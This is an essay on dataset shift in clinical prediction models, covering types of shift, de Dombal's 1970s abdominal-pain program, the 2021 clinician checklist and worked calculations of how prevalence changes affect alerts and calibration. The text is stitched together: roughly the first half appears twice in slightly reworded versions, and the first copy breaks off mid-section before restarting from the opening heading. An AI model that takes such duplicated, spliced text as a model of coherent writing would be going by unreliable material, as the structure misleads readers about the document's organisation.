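# Dataset shift in clinical AI and why clinicians are poorly placed to detect it

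## What dataset shift is and who is expected to notice it

Dataset shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data that the model receives in use. In medicine it arises when a hospital adopts a model built on another hospital's records. It also arises when a hospital keeps the same model but its patients, equipment, treatments or record-keeping habits change. The software keeps producing a number for every patient without showing an error message, and the number may be wrong more often than before. In *dashi*, a paper presenting a software library for finding such shifts, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call this loss of accuracy a silent failure and warn that clinicians may rely on a degraded model without knowing it.

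The job of noticing dataset shift generally falls to the clinicians who use the system, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. Whether clinicians can notice it depends a good deal on what kind of change has happened and on what they can see of a model's failure from the ward.

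### What a clinical prediction model does

A clinical prediction model takes inputs about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, or the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as an example. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients.

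Clinicians set a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. At 10%, a commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX, a surgeon plans advanced surgery for every woman whose estimated risk is 10% or more. The choice is medical rather than statistical, because it means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each advanced operation on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Many hospital models run automatically. The software recalculates the risk as new measurements arrive and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses the threshold. Models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, commonly run this way.

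Checking whether a prediction was right requires the label, meaning the confirmed outcome or diagnosis. For ADNEX, the label is whether the tumour turned out to be malignant. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that labels are often late, expensive or missing. This is much of the reason failing models are hard to catch.

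Given enough labels, one can measure several different things.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women from a later period than its development data.

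Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.91, but a woman with almost certain cancer now gets a risk of about 1%, and nobody crosses the 10% threshold.

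Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. Of these measures, it is the closest to what clinicians experience. A nurse who answers alerts all week gets some sense of how many were worth answering, but can't judge the model's AUROC that way. Positive predictive value leaves out the patients the model missed, however, because they triggered no alert.

Each of these numbers is specific to a model in a particular population. Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the original population, so it doesn't show how the model will perform elsewhere. That requires external validation, which tests the finished model on patients from another hospital or setting, or from a later time.

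### Which part of the data has changed

Write X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and one can split it in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y, P(X,Y), differs between development and use. This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard names for types of shift refer to which factor has changed. P(X) is the mix of patients in terms of the inputs. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for patients with given inputs, which a prediction model estimates. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among patients with the outcome and among those without it.

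- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The example of Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, is a model whose training patients were young and which now meets an older population. A 70-year-old with given test results has the same risk as ever. There are simply more 70-year-olds.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza becomes more common in winter, but a patient with influenza has the same symptoms in January as in October.
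- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes. A new treatment arrives, and patients whose test results once meant a poor outlook now mostly recover.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues, Butler and colleagues and Dolin and colleagues all restrict concept shift to cases where the inputs keep their old distribution, while *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting degraded systems, allows the inputs to change as well. The looser definition would count every label shift as concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes under label shift too. When influenza becomes common, for example, a feverish patient is more likely to have it, by Bayes' rule, even though influenza causes fever as often as before. It seems better to speak of label shift when the changed frequency of the outcome accounts for the entire difference, and to keep concept shift for cases where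 the link between inputs and outcome has changed in some further way. Under pure label shift, an analyst can correct the model's probabilities with the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, as Dolin and colleagues describe, without retraining the model. That correction is not enough if the link itself has changed.

Butler and colleagues add a fourth type, in which P(Y) stays the same and P(X|Y) changes, as when a different scanner produces a different picture of the same disease. They use a fictional example to show the risk of diagnosing the type too quickly. A sepsis model moves to a second hospital and loses accuracy. Analysts see that the inputs differ between the two hospitals and apply the standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment and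 the same patient would get different readings at each hospital. The right remedy was to recalibrate the measurements, but the analysts could not tell from the inputs alone why they differed.

### One event can move everything

The pure types are mostly textbook simplifications. Butler and colleagues write that most shifts in healthcare change several components of P(X,Y) at once. A new laboratory test alone can cause such a shift.

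Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and doctors measure it when they suspect a heart attack. Many hospitals have replaced their older troponin tests with high-sensitivity ones. Dolin and colleagues file a new troponin test under covariate shift, because its results are not comparable with the old results: the numbers entering the model have a different distribution. That is true, but it is only part of what happens. Finlayson and colleagues explain in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that the older tests were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while the newer ones can be positive in a variety of conditions. The input "troponin detectable" therefore goes with a lower chance of a heart attack than it used to, and that is concept shift. One can take the reasoning a step further. If the more sensitive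 test also leads doctors to diagnose small heart attacks that they would once have missed, then the recorded outcome becomes more common and P(Y) moves as well. (This last step is an inference about what could happen, not a finding.)

Hospitals can cause the same sort of compound shift without buying anything. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in when clinicians record information, and which information they record, as covariate and concept shift together, because the decision to order a test carries information. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried. One study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did. If a hospital adds one of these tests to the standard set for every admission, the order no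 longer indicates worry, but the model still scores it as if it did, and risk scores rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

### The computer diagnosis programs of the 1970s

Dataset shift did not begin with machine learning. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace it back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall later found the same failure using data from three sites and attributed it to differences in the conditional probabilities.

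The best-known case comes from Leeds, in England, where Tim de Dombal's group wrote a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain from symptoms and signs. Lea and Jones describe it in "Mind the Gap", a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In 1971 the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of about 300 patients, beating the senior clinicians. In 1976 the group tested it with colleagues at a hospital in Copenhagen, and its accuracy fell to 65%. *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, a commentary on the article by Lilford, a doctor who later worked with de Dombal, mentions differences in age, sex and referral patterns. *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, a country doctor's blog post, relays a longer list from Lea and Jones. Pancreatitis took a different range of forms in the two cities, perhaps because of drinking habits. Copenhagen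 counted patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes as cases of acute abdomen, while the Leeds data left them out, and patients in the two cities described their pain differently.

By 1981, de Dombal's group had described the problem in nearly modern terms. *Geographical variation in disease presentation* drew on international studies of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with upper gastrointestinal bleeding. The prior probability of each disease, P(Y), and the probability of each symptom given the disease, P(X|Y), both varied from place to place by enough to threaten any automated system for clinical decisions. Correcting only for how common each disease was would therefore not have been enough to fix such a system.

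The later record of such programs is mixed. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried computer-aided diagnosis in eight centres with 16,737 patients and reported that it was useful. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same complaint on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, compared with 65% for the clinicians, and Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role there. Researchers discovered both the Copenhagen and Scottish failures by setting up formal tests and counting correct diagnoses.

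### The checklist of 2021

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their letter about a different situation, in which models are already running in hospitals and may not be formally tested. They use "dataset shift" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean that a system underperforms because its development data and deployment data don't match. Under the wider definition, a shift can be harmless. A hospital that starts to admit more young adults has a covariate shift even if the model works well for them. Someone looking for problems therefore can't conclude that a model is failing just because the data have changed.

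Their table sorts fourteen questions for a hospital to ask into three groups, based on what happened in the hospital or the world outside it rather than on which factor of P(X,Y) changed. That makes sense for readers who are more likely to notice a new scanner than a change in a probability distribution.

One cause of dataset shift is a change in technology. An intensive care model that used laboratory tests and vital signs to predict deaths suddenly became less accurate. Researchers traced the drop to a switch between data-management programs, from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Hospitals in the United States also moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes they use to record diagnoses. In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, cited in the supplement, the frequency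 of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed by more than 20%, although the patients were no different. A third example is a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that turned out to depend heavily on which scanner had taken the picture.

Changes in population and setting are closer to what most people would imagine dataset shift to be. For example, an urban hospital may take over rural practices and start to receive their patients. A model that predicts the course of rheumatoid arthritis has an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where it was developed, but only 0.74 at a public hospital for poorer patients. This category also includes new treatments and new diseases. As more people took statins, which lower cholesterol, models of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated.

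Changes in behaviour are, I think it is fair to say of the whole list, the hardest to see coming.

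## What dataset shift is and who is expected to notice it

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. In medicine it arises when a hospital adopts a model built on another hospital's records. It also arises when a hospital keeps the same model but its patients, equipment, treatments or record-keeping habits change. The software still produces a number for every patient, without an error message, but the numbers may be wrong more often than before. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for finding such shifts, calls these losses of accuracy silent failures and warns that clinicians may rely on a degraded model without knowing it.

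Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, that the job of noticing dataset shift generally falls to the clinicians who use the system. Whether they can do it depends a good deal on the kind of shift and on how a failing model appears to them on the ward.

### What a clinical prediction model does

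A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient (the inputs) to estimate the probability that the patient has, or will develop, a condition. The inputs may be age, blood pressure and laboratory results, or the pixels of an X-ray. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients.

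Clinicians set a threshold to turn a model's estimated probability into a decision. With the threshold at 10%, a common recommendation for ADNEX, a surgeon plans advanced surgery for every woman whose estimated risk of malignancy is 10% or more. Choosing a threshold is a medical judgment, because 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each advanced operation on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Many hospital models run automatically, recalculating a patient's risk as new measurements arrive and alerting a nurse or doctor when it crosses the threshold. Models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, commonly run this way.

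Checking whether a prediction was right requires the label, which is the confirmed outcome or diagnosis. For ADNEX, the label is whether the tumour turned out to be malignant. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that labels are often late, expensive or missing. This is much of the reason a failing model is hard to catch.

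Given enough labels, one can measure several different things.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 on 894 women from a later period than those in its development data.

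A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking of patients would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman with almost certain cancer would get a risk of about 1%, and nobody would cross the 10% threshold.

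Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. It is the closest of these measures to what clinicians experience, since a nurse who answers alerts all week gets some sense of how many were worth answering, but no sense of the model's AUROC. However, positive predictive value leaves out the patients the model missed, because they set off no alert.

All of these numbers depend on the population as well as the model. Researchers who test a model on held-back patients from the original population (internal validation) learn little about how it will perform elsewhere. To find out, they need external validation, which tests the finished model on patients from another hospital or setting, or from a later time.

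### Which part of the data has changed

Write X for a patient's inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome, and one can split it in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of patients, as described by the inputs. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for patients with given inputs, which is what a prediction model estimates. P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(X|Y) describes what patients with and without the outcome look like. Dataset shift means that P(X,Y) differs between development and use, and the standard names distinguish shifts by which factor has changed.

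- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The example of Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, is a model whose training patients were young and which now meets an older population. A 70-year-old with given test results has the same risk as ever. There are simply more 70-year-olds.
- Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza becomes more common in winter, but a patient with influenza has the same symptoms in January as in October.
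- Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. A new treatment arrives, and patients whose test results once meant a poor outlook now mostly recover.

Definitions of concept shift vary a little. Fernández-Narro and colleagues, Butler and colleagues, and Dolin and colleagues all require the distribution of inputs to stay the same, while *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting degraded systems, allows it to change as well. The looser definition would include all label shift, because P(Y|X) changes under label shift too. When influenza becomes more common, for example, a feverish patient is more likely to have it, by Bayes' rule, even though influenza causes fever exactly as often as before. It seems better to speak of label shift when the changed frequency of the outcome accounts for the entire difference, and to keep concept shift for cases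 where the link between inputs and outcome has changed in some further way. Under pure label shift, an analyst can correct the model's probabilities with the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, as Dolin and colleagues describe, without retraining anything, but this correction is not enough if the link itself has changed.

Butler and colleagues add a fourth type, in which P(Y) stays the same but P(X|Y) changes, as when a different scanner produces a different image of the same disease. They also use a fictional example to warn against settling on a type too quickly. A sepsis model loses accuracy when it moves to a second hospital. Analysts see that the inputs differ between the two hospitals, but they can't determine the cause from the inputs alone. They apply the standard remedy for covariate shift, which is to give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, and it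 barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would have different readings at each hospital, and the correct repair is to recalibrate the measurements.

### One event can move everything

The pure types of shift are mostly useful for teaching. Butler and colleagues write that shifts in healthcare more often than not change several components of P(X,Y) at once. A new laboratory test, for example, is enough to cause such a shift.

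Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and doctors measure it when they suspect a heart attack. Hospitals have been replacing their older troponin tests with high-sensitivity ones. Dolin and colleagues file a new troponin test under covariate shift, because its results are not comparable with the old results: the numbers entering the model have a different distribution. That is true, but it is only part of what happens. Finlayson and colleagues explain in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that the older tests were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while the newer ones can be positive in a variety of conditions. The input "troponin detectable" therefore goes with a lower chance of a heart attack than it used to, and that is concept shift. One can take the reasoning a step further. If the more sensitive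 test also leads doctors to diagnose small heart attacks that they would once have missed, then the recorded outcome becomes more common and P(Y) moves as well. (This last step is an inference about what could happen, not a finding.)

Hospitals can cause the same sort of compound shift without buying anything. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in when clinicians record information, and which information they record, as covariate and concept shift together. They can be both because the decision to order a test carries information. A doctor who orders a blood test at three in the morning is probably worried. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital adds one of these tests to the standard set for every admission,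 the order no longer signals worry, but the model's formula still counts it as a signal, so risk scores rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

### The computer diagnosis programs of the 1970s

Dataset shift was a problem for clinical models before machine learning. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace it to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall followed up with data from three sites, found the same failure, and attributed it to differences in the conditional probabilities.

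The best-known case comes from Leeds, England, where Tim de Dombal's group wrote a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain from symptoms and signs. Lea and Jones describe it in "Mind the Gap", a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. In 1971 the group tried the program on about 300 patients, and it gave the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, beating the senior clinicians. In 1976 they tested it with colleagues at a hospital in Copenhagen, and accuracy fell to 65%. *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, a commentary on the article by Lilford, a doctor who later worked with de Dombal, mentions differences in age, sex and referral patterns. *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, a country doctor's blog post, relays a longer list from Lea and Jones. Pancreatitis took a different range of forms in the two cities, perhaps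 because of drinking habits. Copenhagen included patients with urinary stones or inflamed fallopian tubes, while the Leeds data left them out. Patients in the two cities also described their pain differently.

By 1981 de Dombal's group had described the problem in nearly modern terms. *Geographical variation in disease presentation* drew on international studies of 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with bleeding from the upper gut. Both the prior probability of each disease, P(Y), and the probability of each symptom given the disease, P(X|Y), varied enough from place to place to threaten any automated system for clinical decisions. Correcting only for how common each disease was would therefore not have been enough.

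Later studies of such programs had mixed results. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried computer-aided diagnosis in eight centres with 16,737 patients and reported that it was useful. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same complaint on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it right in 48 to 59% of cases, compared with 65% for the clinicians. He concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Researchers obtained both the Copenhagen and Scottish results by setting up a formal test and counting correct diagnoses.

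### The checklist of 2021

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their letter for a different situation, in which models are already running in hospitals, perhaps with no formal test under way. They use "dataset shift" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean that a system underperforms because its development data and deployment data don't match. Under the wider definition, a shift can be harmless. For example, a hospital that starts to admit more young adults has a covariate shift even if the model works well for them. Someone monitoring a model therefore can't conclude that it is failing just because the data have changed.

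Their table groups fourteen questions for a hospital to ask by the cause of the shift: changes in technology, population and setting, or behaviour. It doesn't sort them by which factor of P(X,Y) changed. This makes sense for readers who will notice a new scanner well before they notice a change in a probability distribution.

Some dataset shifts come from changes in technology. Researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs, and traced a sudden drop in its accuracy to a switch from one data-management program, CareVue, to another, MetaVision, which recorded even identical measurements in a subtly different way. American hospitals also moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes they use to record diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from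 more than 18 million adults, in which one in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed in frequency by more than 20%, although the patients were much the same from one day to the next.

Changes in population and setting are closer to what most people would imagine as dataset shift. For example, an urban hospital may take over rural practices and start to receive their patients. When a model for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis was moved from a university hospital to a public safety-net hospital, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74. This category also includes new treatments and new diseases. As more people took statins, which lower cholesterol, models of cardiovascular risk drifted out of calibration.

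Changes in behaviour are probably the hardest to anticipate. When the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid in the United States introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, hospitals changed what they recorded. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the recorded death rate among sepsis patients fell. In dermatology, researchers tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identified as harmless, differed by up to 40%. Dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark lesions at different rates. Behavioural changes also include the AI's effects on its users, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

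Finlayson and colleagues then divide the work of catching all this between frontline clinicians and the AI governance committee, the group in a hospital that approves, reviews and can switch off AI tools. Some of the pairs of duties from their checklist:

| What has changed | Frontline clinicians | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners or laboratory tests | Flag changes in how staff acquire data | Compare the devices in use with those the model expects |
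| Record software | Flag errors after an update, and models that behave differently | Review the mapping of variables beforehand; monitor inputs and outputs afterwards |
| Patient population | Report patients unlike those the service usually sees | Track who the patients are, and find groups for whom accuracy is poorer |
| Treatments | Flag models that begin to overpredict or underpredict risk | Monitor accuracy and calibration |
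| Billing incentives | Flag models that depend on diagnosis codes | Monitor accuracy and calibration; ask departments about coming changes |

The committee should also make reporting easy, tell people who report concerns what came of them, and consider running a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its output. Clinicians should keep asking whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed, and note where the model's predictions differ from their own judgement.

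The tasks in the clinicians' column vary widely in difficulty. A radiographer knows when a scanner is new and can report it without statistics, but may not know which models take their input from it. Flagging a model that has begun to overpredict risk is harder because it is a claim about calibration, which has to be assessed across many patients whose outcomes are known. Clinicians also can't rely on noticing that a model disagrees with their own judgement. Models are used partly because they will sometimes disagree with the doctor and be right, so disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and there is no disagreement when both miss the same patient.

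The letter contains no data on how well clinicians perform any of these duties. Several of its best examples, including the skin markings, the diagnosis codes and the intensive care model, came from researchers who analysed the data for the purpose. Its main example of a hospital acting on a fault is the University of Michigan's, which switched off a sepsis model in April 2020 after spurious alerts during the pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues call that case extreme and say that many causes are subtler. Dolin and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that by the time clinicians detect a decline, patients may already have come to significant harm. Finlayson and colleagues ask in their opening paragraph whether clinicians are adequately prepared to recognise when an AI system has stopped working reliably, but their checklist does not answer the question.

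## Theory: how each kind of shift changes a model's alerts and risk estimates

Suppose a hospital runs an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. That is, 80% of patients with the condition set off the alert, and 90% of patients without it don't. When the hospital installs the alert, 10% of patients have the condition. Later the frequency falls to 5%, in a pure label shift. For every 1,000 patients:

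| | Frequency 10% | Frequency 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 10 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 950 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 40/135 = 30% |

A nurse who used to find a real case behind nearly half of the alerts now finds one behind less than a third. The share fell because there are fewer correct alerts, while the number of false alerts has hardly changed.

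Sensitivity is still 80% (40 of 50) and specificity is still 90% (855 of 950). The AUROC doesn't change either. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives a short proof. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the outcome and specificity only on patients without it, so changing the ratio between the two groups affects neither at any threshold, and the AUROC depends only on sensitivity and specificity. Overall accuracy even rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.5%, because the alert classifies healthy patients correctly more often than sick ones, and there are now more healthy patients.

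The effect is much larger for rare conditions. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that doctors check at intervals. The organisers scored the 11 finalists on 100 normal images for each abnormal one, to match routine practice. Several models ranked the images well, but most had low positive predictive values. At that ratio, a detector that finds 90% of the abnormal images needs a specificity of 99.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. One team's model had an AUROC of 0.78 during development and a positive predictive value of about 1% at 90% sensitivity, little better than flagging every image.

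However, van Amsterdam notes that in systematic reviews of diagnostic models, sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. A likely reason is that where a disease is rarer, the cases are often milder, which also changes P(X|Y).

### Correcting the risk estimates

Many models display a risk as well as an alert, and label shift makes those risks wrong in a predictable way. The correction is easiest to derive with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is

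P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The left side is the patient's odds of having the condition, given the inputs. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical these inputs are of patients with the condition than of patients without it. The second factor is the prior odds, which depend only on how common the condition is. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio alone and changes the prior odds, so

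new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

When the outcome's frequency falls from 10% to 5%, its prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, a ratio of 9/19, or about 0.474. For a patient with a stated risk of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.118, which is a probability of 10.6%. The model still displays 20%, nearly twice the true risk.

The same rule gives the results in the alert example. An alert is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives odds of 8/9 (a probability of 47%) before the change and 8/19 (30%) after it.

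Halving every risk would overcorrect the high ones. A stated 90%, for example, should become 81%. To keep treating patients whose true risk is at least 20%, a hospital can either correct the scores or raise the threshold for the uncorrected scores to 34.5%. Either change keeps the ranking of patients the same but reduces the number of alerts, which lowers sensitivity.

A rise in a condition's frequency is arguably more dangerous than a fall, because the model then understates risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If this is a pure label shift, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 36%.

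*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical imaging tasks and found that changes in prevalence worsened calibration and made previously tuned thresholds unsuitable, but did not affect the AUROC. Knowing the new prevalence was enough to recalibrate the models, so no individual outcomes were needed.

If nobody knows the new frequency, an analyst can sometimes estimate it from the model's output. In the worked example, the share of patients who set off the alert is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), where p is the frequency of the condition. A fall in the alert rate from 17% to 13.5% therefore implies that p has fallen from 10% to 5%. An algorithm by Saerens and colleagues estimates the frequency from the full set of predicted probabilities. It assumes that these probabilities were calibrated to begin with. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum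 Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that those of modern neural networks generally are not, but they found that the algorithm works very well if the network is calibrated first. All of these methods also assume that the shift is a label shift.

### When the mix of patients changes

Van Amsterdam also proves that if a model's risk estimates are correct for every kind of patient, they stay correct under any covariate shift that doesn't introduce kinds of patients absent from the development data.

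Few models are accurate for every kind of patient. Suppose a model's risk estimates are correct for patients under 75, but for older patients, who were scarce in the development data, it estimates a risk of 20% when the true risk is 35%. If 5% of the hospital's patients are older, the average error is 0.75 percentage points, and nobody is likely to notice. If a nursing home opens nearby and that share rises to 40%, the average error rises to 6 points, even though the model's error for older patients hasn't changed. If the hospital gained young adults instead, the average error would fall.

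So the size of a covariate shift is a poor guide to its harm. Consistent with this, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, an analysis of intensive care models across hospitals, found that the measured distance between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

A perfectly calibrated model can become worse at ranking patients when it is used in a different population. In one of van Amsterdam's examples, a model that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular events from age and diabetes is moved from general practice to a diabetes clinic. Every patient at the clinic has diabetes, so diabetes no longer helps to separate them, and the AUROC will probably fall, although the predicted risks can all still be correct.

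van Amsterdam connects these results to the direction of cause and effect. A diagnostic model typically reasons from effects back to a cause, for example from chest pain to a heart attack. A new mix of patients then means a new frequency of the disease, so discrimination should hold and calibration should suffer. A prognostic model typically reasons forward from causes, such as age and cholesterol, to a later outcome. There, calibration should hold and discrimination should change.

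The evidence for this is suggestive so far. Among 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and the data didn't allow a test of the theory's predictions about calibration. If the theory is right, AUROC is the measure least likely to change for a diagnostic model, so a hospital that tracks only AUROC could miss a shift.

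It is also hard to know whether a shift is purely covariate. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests dropping the requirement that P(Y|X) stays fixed, because a change in an unmeasured factor that influences both the inputs and the outcome will change both P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose that smoking raises the risk of a disease and the model has no input for smoking. If the new patients are older and also smoke more, a 70-year-old with given test results has a different risk than before. Dolin and colleagues propose a test for covariate shift that assumes P(Y|X) is stable, and they acknowledge that this assumption typically can't be verified in practice without a separate test.

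### When the same inputs go with a different risk

When the condition has its original frequency of 10%, the alert goes off for 170 of every 1,000 patients, and 80 of those have the condition. Suppose a new preventive treatment works well in the patients the model flags, while a new cause that does not show up in the model's inputs becomes common among the others. The condition still affects 100 of every 1,000 patients, but only 40 of them are now among the 170 flagged. Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40%, and positive predictive value from 47% to 24%.

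The inputs have the same distribution as before, and so do the scores, because each score is calculated from the inputs. The model still produces 170 alerts per 1,000 patients. A dashboard showing average age, missing laboratory values, the spread of risk scores and the number of alerts per week would look the same.

Monitoring that uses only unlabelled data cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. Anything calculated from such data is some function T(X) of the inputs, and the distribution of T(X) depends only on P(X). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and illustrates it with data on consumer loans and card fraud. Artificial changes to the inputs moved the monitoring measures a good deal. Changes to the link between inputs and outcomes did not move them at all in any time window. This result was guaranteed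 because the measures never used the outcomes. When both changes happened together, the readings were identical to those for the input change alone, so the monitors detected the change in inputs but missed the change in how inputs related to outcomes.

The paper suggests that disagreement between several models could help cover this blind spot. It could reveal unusual combinations of inputs that simpler checks miss. But disagreement between fixed models depends only on the inputs, X, so by the paper's own argument it can't reveal a pure concept shift.

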